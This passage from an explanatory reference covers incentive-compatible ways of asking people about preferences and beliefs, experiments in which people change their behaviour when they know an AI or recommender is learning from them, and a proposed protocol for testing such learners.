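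Their result applies to questions fixed in advance. With adaptive questions, random payment can strengthen the incentive to lie. If the experimenter in the ticket example tosses a coin to decide which choice to pay, honesty is worth (5+4)/2 = 4.50 on average and lying is worth (4+7.5)/2 = 5.75. Both possible payments now come at the end, so lying is better for her at any δ. To keep her honest, he would have to pay for the second choice less than 2/9 of the time.

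Healy gives an even shorter example. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c picks one of the three, then picks again from the remaining two. If each pick is equally likely to be paid, she can choose a and then b, or b and then a, and have the same chance of getting each. If the second pick is more likely to be paid, she does better to choose b first and a second.

Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, describe a case in which random payment works for some people and fails for others. In a weather version of that case, an experimenter gives a person $1 to spend on either rain tickets or dry tickets, which cost $1 each and pay $1 if the weather matches. He then raises the price of the kind she chose to $1.33, cuts the other to $0.67 and asks her to choose again. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance of dry weather. If she chooses honestly, she can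 expect 61 cents on average, but if she first buys a rain ticket to make the dry ones cheaper, she can expect 67.5 cents. If she thinks the chance is 85 percent, she can expect 74 cents from choosing honestly and 71 cents from the false first choice. She is honest only if she is at least 80 percent sure (this reference's calculation).

Healy recommends paying from an equivalent fixed list, which keeps the interview short and the answers honest. In the ticket example, the experimenter still asks two questions, but he draws the payment from all three rows of the list. He fills in the answer she didn't give, since someone who takes $5 over the ticket would surely also take $7.50.

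| Row drawn | Honest | Pretends to prefer the ticket to $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 or the ticket | Ticket, worth 4 | Ticket, worth 4 |
| $5 or the ticket | $5 | Ticket, worth 4 |
| $7.50 or the ticket | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Average | 5.50 | 5.17 |

The lie no longer gains her anything, because the $7.50 row was on the list from the start. The experimenter can draw the row beforehand and seal it in an envelope to show her that her answers won't change it. This works whenever her answers determine what she would choose in every row. Healy knows of only one researcher who has used the idea, though it saves many questions.

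Paying for one randomly chosen answer can give people a reason to lie even when the list of questions is fixed. In an example that Healy takes from the economist Charles Holt, a ticket pays $3 or nothing at even odds. A person prefers the ticket to $1 but prefers $2 to the ticket. She is asked about both choices, and a coin toss decides which one counts. If she answers honestly, she has a 25 percent chance of getting nothing. If she claims to prefer the $1, she is sure to get at least $1. She may therefore lie if she strongly dislikes the risk of getting nothing and thinks of the whole session as one gamble.

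According to *Separated Decisions*, random payment fails when people see a whole price list at once, but works when they see the rows in random order on separate screens. People then switch back and forth between the money and the lottery more often. A halving search would miss this inconsistency because it relies on each person switching only once and skips the questions that would reveal further switches.

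### What Echenique and Prasad guarantee

In Echenique and Prasad's general model, a person's type represents her preferences or beliefs. The learner repeatedly asks her to choose between two outcomes, and each pair can depend on her earlier answers. At the end, the learner estimates her type and carries out only her last choice.

They call an algorithm incentive compatible if, after enough questions, no strategy is likely to gain her more than a small amount τ over answering honestly. They then count how many questions the learner needs both for incentive compatibility and to estimate an honest person's type accurately. Ordinary halving never becomes incentive compatible. In the ticket example with only the last choice paid, she gets 4 if she answers honestly and 7.50 if she tells the lie.

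Exhaustive search does meet the definition. The learner asks the person to compare her current favourite with the next option, keeps the one she chooses, and repeats until it has tried them all. It then gives her the winner. Lying can only hurt her, because an option she rejects never comes back. The search takes 100 comparisons for a packing bench that can be set from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and about a million for a workstation with three such settings.

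### Attitudes to risk

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a rising price list. The experimenter offers $1 or the ticket, then $2 or the ticket, and so on, and stops when the person takes the money. Suppose he then pays for one of the questions he asked, drawn at random. If she stops at offer T, she gets T dollars with probability 1/T and otherwise the ticket, which is worth

T × (1/T) + 4 × (1 − 1/T) = 5 − 4/T.

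Stopping honestly at $4 gives her 4, while holding out until $10 gives her 4.60. Anyone else who values the ticket at all would also hold out until the end, so the experimenter would learn nothing (this reference's calculation).

Echenique and Prasad make the chance of getting the money fall steeply with each offer. They prove that, if it falls steeply enough, a person whose true value is on the list takes the money exactly one step too late. Her choice still misstates her value, but the experimenter can correct for this and recover any person's value to within two steps of the list. Since the payment depends only on where she ends up, he can also find that point by repeatedly halving the list. The number of questions then grows as log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the error he will accept.

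So making honesty worthwhile takes few extra questions here, but it weakens the incentive. With ten offers, the proof requires the chance of getting the money to fall at least twentyfold at each step, which leaves less than one chance in 500 billion at the tenth offer. This condition is stricter than necessary. In the ticket example, for people whose values are whole dollars, the chance only needs to fall by slightly more than half each time, but it still drops below 1 in 500 by the tenth offer (this reference's calculations). Few people would think hard about a choice that almost never counts. Paying from the full list also takes only a few questions, and it gives every row the same chance.

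### Beliefs and scoring rules

A learner may want to know what a person believes, such as how likely she thinks a delivery is to arrive late. A scoring rule pays her according to the probabilities she reports and what then happens. It is proper if she maximises her expected payment by reporting what she believes. The squared-error rule for weighting drivers' traffic reports relied on the same principle.

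The obvious rule, which pays her the probability she gave to whatever happened, is not proper. The spherical scoring rule divides that payment by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 0.6:

| Reported chance of rain | Spherical payment if it rains | Spherical payment if it stays dry | Expected spherical payment | Expected payment under the obvious rule |
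|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.721 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.679 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.60 |

Under the obvious rule she does best to claim that rain is certain. Under the spherical rule she does best to report 0.6.

Echenique and Prasad use the spherical rule to construct questions, so she never has to state a probability:

1. Start with the set of all possible beliefs.
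2. Pick a random way of splitting the set in two, and choose a pair of beliefs in the set that differ in that direction.
3. Offer her two bets, each with the payments that the spherical rule would make for one of these beliefs.
4. Discard every belief that doesn't fit her choice, and repeat.
5. At the end, pay her according to the last bet she chose and what actually happens.

If she answers honestly, the beliefs the learner has not ruled out are all close to her own, so the last two bets are both nearly the best the rule could offer her. Pretending to believe something quite different leads to last bets that suit the false belief and are worth less to her. But she has a reason to exaggerate if the learner finds each probability by repeated halving, asking her to choose between a bet on one event and a sure amount that it raises or lowers. She can then claim to be almost certain of the last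 event it asks about and collect a large sure payment.

The table compares how the number of questions depends on the number of possible events (n) and the error allowed in the probabilities (ε). The last column leaves out unknown constant factors, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Honest? | Growth | At n = 10 and ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving for each event | No | n log(n/ε) | 53 |
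| Bets from the scoring rule | Nearly | n^1.5 log n log(n/ε) | 386 |
| Exhaustive search | Exactly | (n/ε)ⁿ | 10²³ |

Echenique and Prasad describe the number of extra questions their algorithm needs, compared with halving, as subpolynomial. That is true for accuracy, since both question counts grow with the logarithm of 1/ε. But the formulas also differ by a factor of √n log n, where n is the number of events. This factor is about 7 for ten events and 46 for a hundred.

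The algorithm needs events that the learner can eventually observe. It also assumes that the person values a bet at its average payment and never answers by mistake. A single wrong answer can make the algorithm discard her real belief.

Small lies and careless answers barely reduce her expected payment. In the rain example, reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers it by about 0.003, or 3 cents if the maximum is $10. People may also misunderstand the rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises research in which a scoring-rule method led to systematically larger errors than asking people without any incentive, and better numeracy didn't help them with this method. A plain question may therefore be best when nobody has a reason to hide the belief.

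### Later work and AI assistants

There seems to be little published theory on robots or AI assistants that choose questions for people who may answer strategically. The closest work is on recommender systems. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) argue that these systems have to explore or ask about users' preferences and should account for everyone's incentives. But they consider strategic behaviour more typical of content suppliers than of users, and focus their discussion of it on the suppliers.

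Jee (2022), in *Treatment and Welfare Learning for Policymakers*, describes an algorithm for adaptive experiments that learns both how well treatments work and which ones participants prefer. He designed it to reveal those preferences even if participants behave strategically or distrust what the experimenter tells them. In marketing, Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues discuss how to combine adaptive questions with real consequences for the answers, and study consumers' preferences for PlayStation 4 bundles.

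An assistant that shares its user's goal can usually ask adaptive questions safely. But a customer has a reason to understate her budget if a shop's assistant asks about it to decide what discount to offer.

### Watching or asking

All the guarantees in this section assume that the person cares only about the payment for her answers. If the learner later uses its estimate in deployment, she again has a reason to mislead it. Suppose the experimenter pays from a long, evenly spaced list of amounts between $0 and $10. If she overstates the ticket's value by d dollars, she loses d²/20 dollars on average. Suppose also that he will later buy tickets from her, and that each dollar of overstatement gains her 1 cent in every later round. At a δ of 0.9, those rounds have a total weight of 9, so she gains 0.09d dollars from the lie and does best to overstate by 90 cents. At 0.99, the weight is 99, and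 she does best to claim the highest value on the scale (this reference's calculation). The experimenter can multiply the payments for her answers by ten, which reduces the 90-cent overstatement to 9 cents, or credibly promise not to use the answers later.

| | Watching | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of lying | Pay or comfort lost during the false demonstration | None, unless the learner carries out some of the answers |
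| Speed | Slow if informative situations are rare | Fast, especially with adaptive questions |
| Noise | Occasional slips average out over many actions | An early mistake can mislead a halving search for good |
| Payment | Often part of the task already | Needs a budget and options that the learner can really deliver |

If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, about 30 percent of seven-question searches contain at least one error. A method can recover from an error if it updates probabilities, but not if it discards every option that doesn't fit an answer.

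In the warehouse, the operator could ask the worker which shelves are hard to reach. She has no reason to lie, and he would otherwise need weeks of records to find out. Her answer about her comfortable pace would be less reliable, because she loses nothing by naming a low figure in an interview. To ask about pace, he could offer her several choices between a faster shift with a bonus and a slower shift without one, then pick one of these choices at random and let her work the shift she chose. Even then, she will understate what she can do if she expects her answers to set the pace of every later shift.

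## Testing how people behave when they know a system is learning from them

Abeler and colleagues studied order pickers who had something to gain from holding back but hardly did so. In bargaining experiments, by contrast, people who knew that an AI was learning from them gave up money even when they had nothing to gain from it later. A designer who only weighs loss now against discounted gain later could therefore be wrong in either direction, so it is worth testing a system on its own users.

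### Turning down money to train an AI

These experiments use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total.

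In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to split in each round. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and half came from an AI and half from another person. The experimenters told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. Every round also showed these participants a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

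The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the offers between $1 and $3, which the paper classes as unfair (p = 0.01). The two groups did not differ detectably on offers of $4 to $6. The paper shows acceptance rates in a chart and doesn't give the percentages in its text, but its test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers (this reference's calculation), so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

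Rejecting all twelve unfair offers cost a player only 5 cents on average, because she received 5 percent of her earnings from one randomly drawn round. In the follow-up session, the bonus would be 15 percent. If the round that counted there was against the trained AI, she would recover the 5 cents as long as her rejections had raised its offers by 33 cents on average (this reference's calculation). The discounted-payoff model therefore predicts more rejections in this group, if people believed their own choices would noticeably affect the AI.

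These rejections were misreports if the AI was meant to estimate the lowest offer each person would normally accept, just as a buyer misreports by refusing a price below her value. But if it was meant to estimate what people consider fair, the rejections may have been more informative than ordinary choices. Treiman describes a similar ambiguity in Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. People who know they are training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, but a car that never runs short yellow lights could be more dangerous in a city where drivers often do.

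### When the benefit goes to someone else, or to nobody

People in the first experiment may have rejected offers in order to improve their own position in the follow-up. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 339 people in three groups. One group expected to meet the AI they trained, the second knew that only other participants would meet it, and the third was again a control group.

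Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each). The gap was about 0.62 standard deviations for people training the AI for themselves and 0.69 for those training it for others. The two training groups didn't differ significantly from each other, but with groups of this size, the true rejection rate could still be up to about 0.2 standard deviations higher among people training the AI for themselves (this reference's calculations).

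A model in which people care only about their own discounted payoff predicts that the second group will behave like the control group. Adding other people's payoffs to the person's own could explain such similar results, but only if she values a stranger's later gain about as much as her own. Reciprocity could also explain them, since she might expect other participants to train a fair AI for her in return.

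Neither explanation fits another version of the experiment very well. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, the researchers told some people that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI they trained, and the results were again very similar. These participants could still have imagined that someone outside the study would use the AI.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, and in each one people changed their behaviour to make the AI's proposals fairer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also removed the webcam icon to test whether people behaved better only because they felt watched, and people still gave up money, according to Government Technology.

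The researchers didn't ask participants why they rejected offers. Kool suggests in the WashU release that the mention of training may just have brought out an existing tendency to turn down unfair offers: "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences." The stakes were also small. Treiman and colleagues cite research in which people accepted more unfair offers when more money was involved, so a worker might be less willing to give up a day's pay for fairness than a participant was to give up a few cents.

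### A habit that outlasts the training

Participants played again two or three days after the first session, and this time the experimenters told them that their choices would not train an AI. The people who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not, although the first session had taken only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

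The discounted-payoff model predicts that these people would return to their literal behaviour, because their choices no longer affected later rounds. For a designer, this means that switching off the learning and telling people so may not be enough to get literal demonstrations from those who have already taught the system.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role to test whether people deliberate about the consequences of training it. In three experiments, people responded to offers as before, but the AI they trained would later respond to proposals from them or from other participants. Someone who plans to offer the AI $2 and keep $8 should accept low offers now, because this earns her money and teaches the AI to accept low offers from her. She has no trade-off to weigh, so the model predicts the same choice at any δ. Participants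 nevertheless rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues infer that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The prediction is weaker for someone who intends to propose an even split, since she gains nothing from an AI that accepts less.

| What people knew about the AI | What their own discounted payoff predicts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| It would make offers to them later | More rejections than the control group, if later offers improve enough | More rejections |
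| It would make offers only to others | Same as the control group | More rejections |
| Nobody in the study would meet it | Same as the control group | More rejections |
| They had trained it earlier but no longer did | Same as the control group | More rejections |
| It would respond to their own proposals later | Accept low offers | Rejected unfair offers |

Only the first row agrees with the model, and a simple wish to reject unfair offers explains that row just as well.

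These results come from a game that involves a familiar idea of fairness, and they may not carry over to a task where people's obvious motive is to make their own lives easier. People may even have fewer scruples with machines. Treiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine than to a person.

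### Clicking with later recommendations in mind

Recommendation systems use people's past behavior to choose songs, videos or products for them. Most treat a click as a sign of what the user thinks of that item. But a user who would enjoy a cat video may skip it because she doesn't want a feed full of cats.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model this as a repeated game:

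1. The platform commits to an algorithm and to a set of user models, each of which is a guess about how some kind of user behaves.
2. The user, who knows both, chooses how she will respond to each possible recommendation.
3. In each round, the platform recommends something, the user responds, and the platform applies Bayes's rule to update the probability of each user model.

A naive user does what is best for her in each round, so her behaviour can be taken at face value. A strategic user considers how her responses will change what the platform recommends. Cen and colleagues show that strategic behaviour can also help the platform, if its interests are close enough to the user's and its algorithm stays the same. But the data are then a poor guide to what she would do under a different algorithm, and even a change that looks like an improvement can make things worse.

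This example, made up for this reference, shows how. A music service earns more the longer people listen. It has two user models, a pop fan and a mixed listener, and plays only pop to pop fans and both pop and jazz to mixed listeners. One listener presses "like" only for her favourite songs, which are all pop, but she gets bored if she never hears jazz. The table shows the probability, under each model, of each way of responding to one pop song and one jazz song. The last column is for a third model, which the service adds later.

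| What she does | Pop fan | Mixed listener | Jazz fan (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the pop song, ignores the jazz song | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Ignores the pop song, likes the jazz song | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

If she responds literally, the service classifies her as a pop fan and plays only pop, so she listens less. If she instead marks jazz songs as liked, the service classifies her as a mixed listener and plays the mixture she wants, so she keeps listening.

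Then the service adds the third model and plays only jazz to anyone who fits it. Her record now fits the jazz fan best. After five such pairs, with equal starting odds, the service assigns a 99 percent probability to her being a jazz fan. Both sides are worse off until she notices and changes her clicks. If she had been literal all along, the new model would have made no difference, because her record would still have fitted the pop fan best.

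Liking jazz songs in this way is a misreport by this reference's definitions, because it gives the service a less accurate idea of her favourites. But her interests don't conflict with the service's. She misleads it because it acts badly on a correct estimate, just as someone might tell a cooking robot that she likes less salt than she does because the robot always adds too much.

Cen and colleagues' model doesn't discount later rounds. They assume that a user wants the best long-run payoff, reasoning that people think about how a platform uses their data without much regard for when. Under this assumption, waiting before using the data, as Haghtalab and colleagues propose, doesn't discourage strategic behaviour.

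Some platforms look for signals that users don't consciously control, such as how long they pause on a post. This works until users learn about it and start controlling how they scroll. Cen and colleagues instead recommend what they call trustworthy algorithms, which give users no incentive to be strategic and guarantee them a minimum average payoff. They suggest letting users choose between algorithms and giving them ways to provide feedback. In the example, a "play me a mixture" button would let the listener go back to liking her favourite songs.

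Users with unusual tastes have a further reason to distort their behaviour. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) summarises a model by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata in which strategic users exaggerate how they differ from other groups, and this affects minorities in particular. Suppose that 10 percent of a service's users are folk fans, who like 60 percent of chart hits, while everyone else likes 90 percent. If a user likes a hit, the probability that she is a folk fan falls to 7 percent. If she ignores it, the probability rises to 31 percent, and after a second ignored hit it reaches 64 percent (this reference's calculation). A folk fan who enjoys both hits may therefore ignore them so that the service doesn't mistake her for a typical user. A typical user has less reason to do this, because the service starts with a 90 percent probability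 that she is typical.

### The music player experiment

Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether people behave strategically. They recruited 750 people and analysed the data of 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose the songs at random, whatever the listener did, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in recommendations.

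The experiment varied two things independently. Half of the participants expected to receive personal recommendations after the sessions, while the other half believed the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, a third of the participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, a third read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest received no such information.

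People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't (p < 0.001). They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls, and listened to each song for about 18 percent less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information, so most of this looks like teaching rather than misreporting.

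People also behaved differently depending on what they read about the algorithm. Those who read that likes counted most used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time counted most. The second group also pressed these buttons less than people who read nothing about the algorithm. Their listening times varied more from song to song, as one would expect if they listened longer to songs they wanted more of, but this difference was not statistically significant.

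A participant may also press a button just because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain all the results. People who expected recommendations used the player's other controls more, although the instructions didn't mention those controls. People who read about listening time used the like button less, although their instructions didn't mention that button. These arguments are convincing for the effect of expecting recommendations, but less so for the extra likes from people who had just read that likes count.

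Participants who expected recommendations and those who did not showed no significant difference in how they responded to the description of the algorithm. If participants were forward-looking, the description should have affected only those who expected recommendations, because the others had no reason to care how the algorithm learned. Cen and colleagues note that people may bring habits from real platforms into the laboratory. Participants may also have wanted the algorithm to understand them even when they gained nothing from it, as in the bargaining experiments. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

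One comparison between groups fits the discounted-payoff model better. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week, but only 1.5 among less frequent users (p = 0.03 for the difference). Frequent users probably had more to gain from good recommendations, though they may also have known better how to get them. Age made less difference than the researchers expected. Participants under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older ones used the buttons more.

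In a survey after the experiment, 53 percent said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between the two sessions. Nearly half said they behave strategically on the platforms they normally use. Some browse in private mode, keep separate accounts for different moods, or ignore things they like so that they don't get too many of them. The question asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it and gave examples of both. This encouraged such answers, so the actual share who behave strategically may be lower.

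### People who get used to a robot

Most of the evidence on robots concerns how people adapt over repeated encounters. Suppose a self-driving car repeatedly merges in front of a human driver. She brakes to let it in the first few times, but then she may speed up to pass it or stop it from merging. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, argue that most methods for planning a robot's behaviour around people don't account for this, because they assume a person will always respond to the same action in the same way.

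In this framework, the robot can't directly observe the person's strategy, which changes in response to what the robot does. The robot keeps several models of how the strategy might change and assigns a probability to each. It updates these probabilities after every interaction, then chooses actions for their effect on the person's later behaviour as well as on her next move.

Sagheb and colleagues tested this in two studies, one with 11 people interacting with a drone and one with 20 people driving a simulated car next to a self-driving one. Robots that used earlier methods influenced people at first, but over more than 25 interactions people learned to avoid or ignore them. Robots based on the new framework kept more of their influence. Sagheb and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Cooper and colleagues (2019), in which robots quickly lost their influence over people in a simple repeated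 driving task.

These studies show that a person's first responses can be a poor guide to her later ones, even if her goals stay the same. A robot that estimates a driver's preferences from her first week may therefore get them wrong even if she acts honestly. The studies don't show that people misreport their preferences. The driver who speeds up may have learned that the car always gives way, so that speeding up is now her best action in that round, or she may want to discourage the car from cutting in tomorrow.

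An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling half of the drivers, truthfully, that the car's memory is erased after each encounter. Drivers who have only learned how the car behaves would speed up equally often in both groups, while drivers who want to change its later behaviour would speed up less often in the group told about the erasure.

### A protocol for testing a learner

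The following protocol is this reference's own proposal, based on these experiments. It uses the warehouse as an example but can be adapted to other learners.

1. **Find a standard to compare with.** Without one, a tester can see that people changed their behaviour but not whether the estimate became more or less accurate. In a laboratory, the tester can set people's preferences by paying them for particular outcomes, as Ho and colleagues did with coloured tiles. In a warehouse, an outside researcher could measure workers' comfortable pace in paid trials and promise never to pass individual results to the operator.
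2. **Record a baseline first.** Since training an AI can leave people with new habits, the baseline has to come before anyone mentions learning. A control group should continue under the baseline conditions throughout, to show how much people change through practice alone.
3. **Vary whether the robot learns from people.** The tester can tell everyone that the system records their work, and then randomly choose whose records the robot will use and inform each group. This avoids secret recording.
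4. **Vary the number of later rounds.** At the earlier figures of 2 dollars lost and 3 dollars gained per shift, ten slow shifts pay a perfectly patient worker only if at least seven easier ones follow. The tester could compare groups with 3 and 60 later shifts.
5. **Vary who benefits.** The robot could use a worker's record to set her own pace, a colleague's pace or nobody's.
6. **Compare early with late demonstrations.** If the learner keeps updating, workers who have been holding back should speed up near the end, but only if they know when it is. The tester should therefore tell some workers how many shifts remain and give others a random end date.

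In step 3, the tester should ask for consent before dividing people into groups. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that people who agree to AI training may differ from those who refuse. If the tester divides people first, a difference between the groups may reflect who agreed to take part.

A tester needs about 120 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first bargaining experiment. Detecting a difference of that size between two such effects, for example between the effect on workers who benefit themselves and the effect on workers whose colleagues benefit, requires about 240 in each group. A good baseline reduces these numbers. If people's baseline pace correlates at 0.8 with their later pace, about 44 people per group are enough for the simpler comparison (this reference's calculations). Studies with 11 or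 20 people can show how individuals adapt, but can detect only very large differences between groups.

Misreporting should be strongest when the person benefits from it and has many later rounds ahead. If people change their behaviour by the same amount whoever benefits, as in the bargaining experiments, fairness, habit or a reaction to being watched is a more likely reason. If people don't change their behaviour, they may be honest or may not have realised that they could gain. The tester can find out which by explaining the incentive clearly to another group. The difference matters because workers who haven't noticed the incentive may discover it later or hear about it from a colleague.

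Several innocent explanations can produce the same slow shift as a misreport:

| Explanation | How it can look like misreporting | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The person picks an action that costs her money | Errors usually go in both directions, while misreports favour her |
| Fatigue | She slows down late in a shift or a long learning phase | People whose records the robot doesn't use slow down too |
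| Practice | She speeds up over time, as if she had stopped holding back | People with no known end date speed up by the same amount |
| Teaching | She gives up pay to do something unusual | The robot's estimate moves closer to the independent standard |
| A real change | Her comfortable pace falls, for example because of a sore back | A new trial with the outside researcher gives the same lower pace |
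| Misunderstanding | She changes a behaviour that the robot ignores | Her account of how the robot learns is wrong |
| A wish for fairness | She turns down a reward to make a point | She does the same when nobody will use the result |

Teaching is the hardest of these to rule out, because a person also has more reason to teach when she herself will benefit and the robot will be in use for a long time. Steps 4 and 5 can't separate teaching from misreporting, so the tester needs the independent standard from step 1. Habit complicates step 6, because a worker used to a slow pace may keep it until her last day. A steady pace at the end therefore doesn't prove that she was honest at the beginning.

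The tester should also ask people what they thought the robot was learning and whether they changed anything because of it. These questions should come after the last round, so that they don't give people the idea of changing their behavior, and should not include examples. Someone who took on a run of heavy orders to show the robot how long such orders take will probably say so, but someone who held back has a reason not to admit it.
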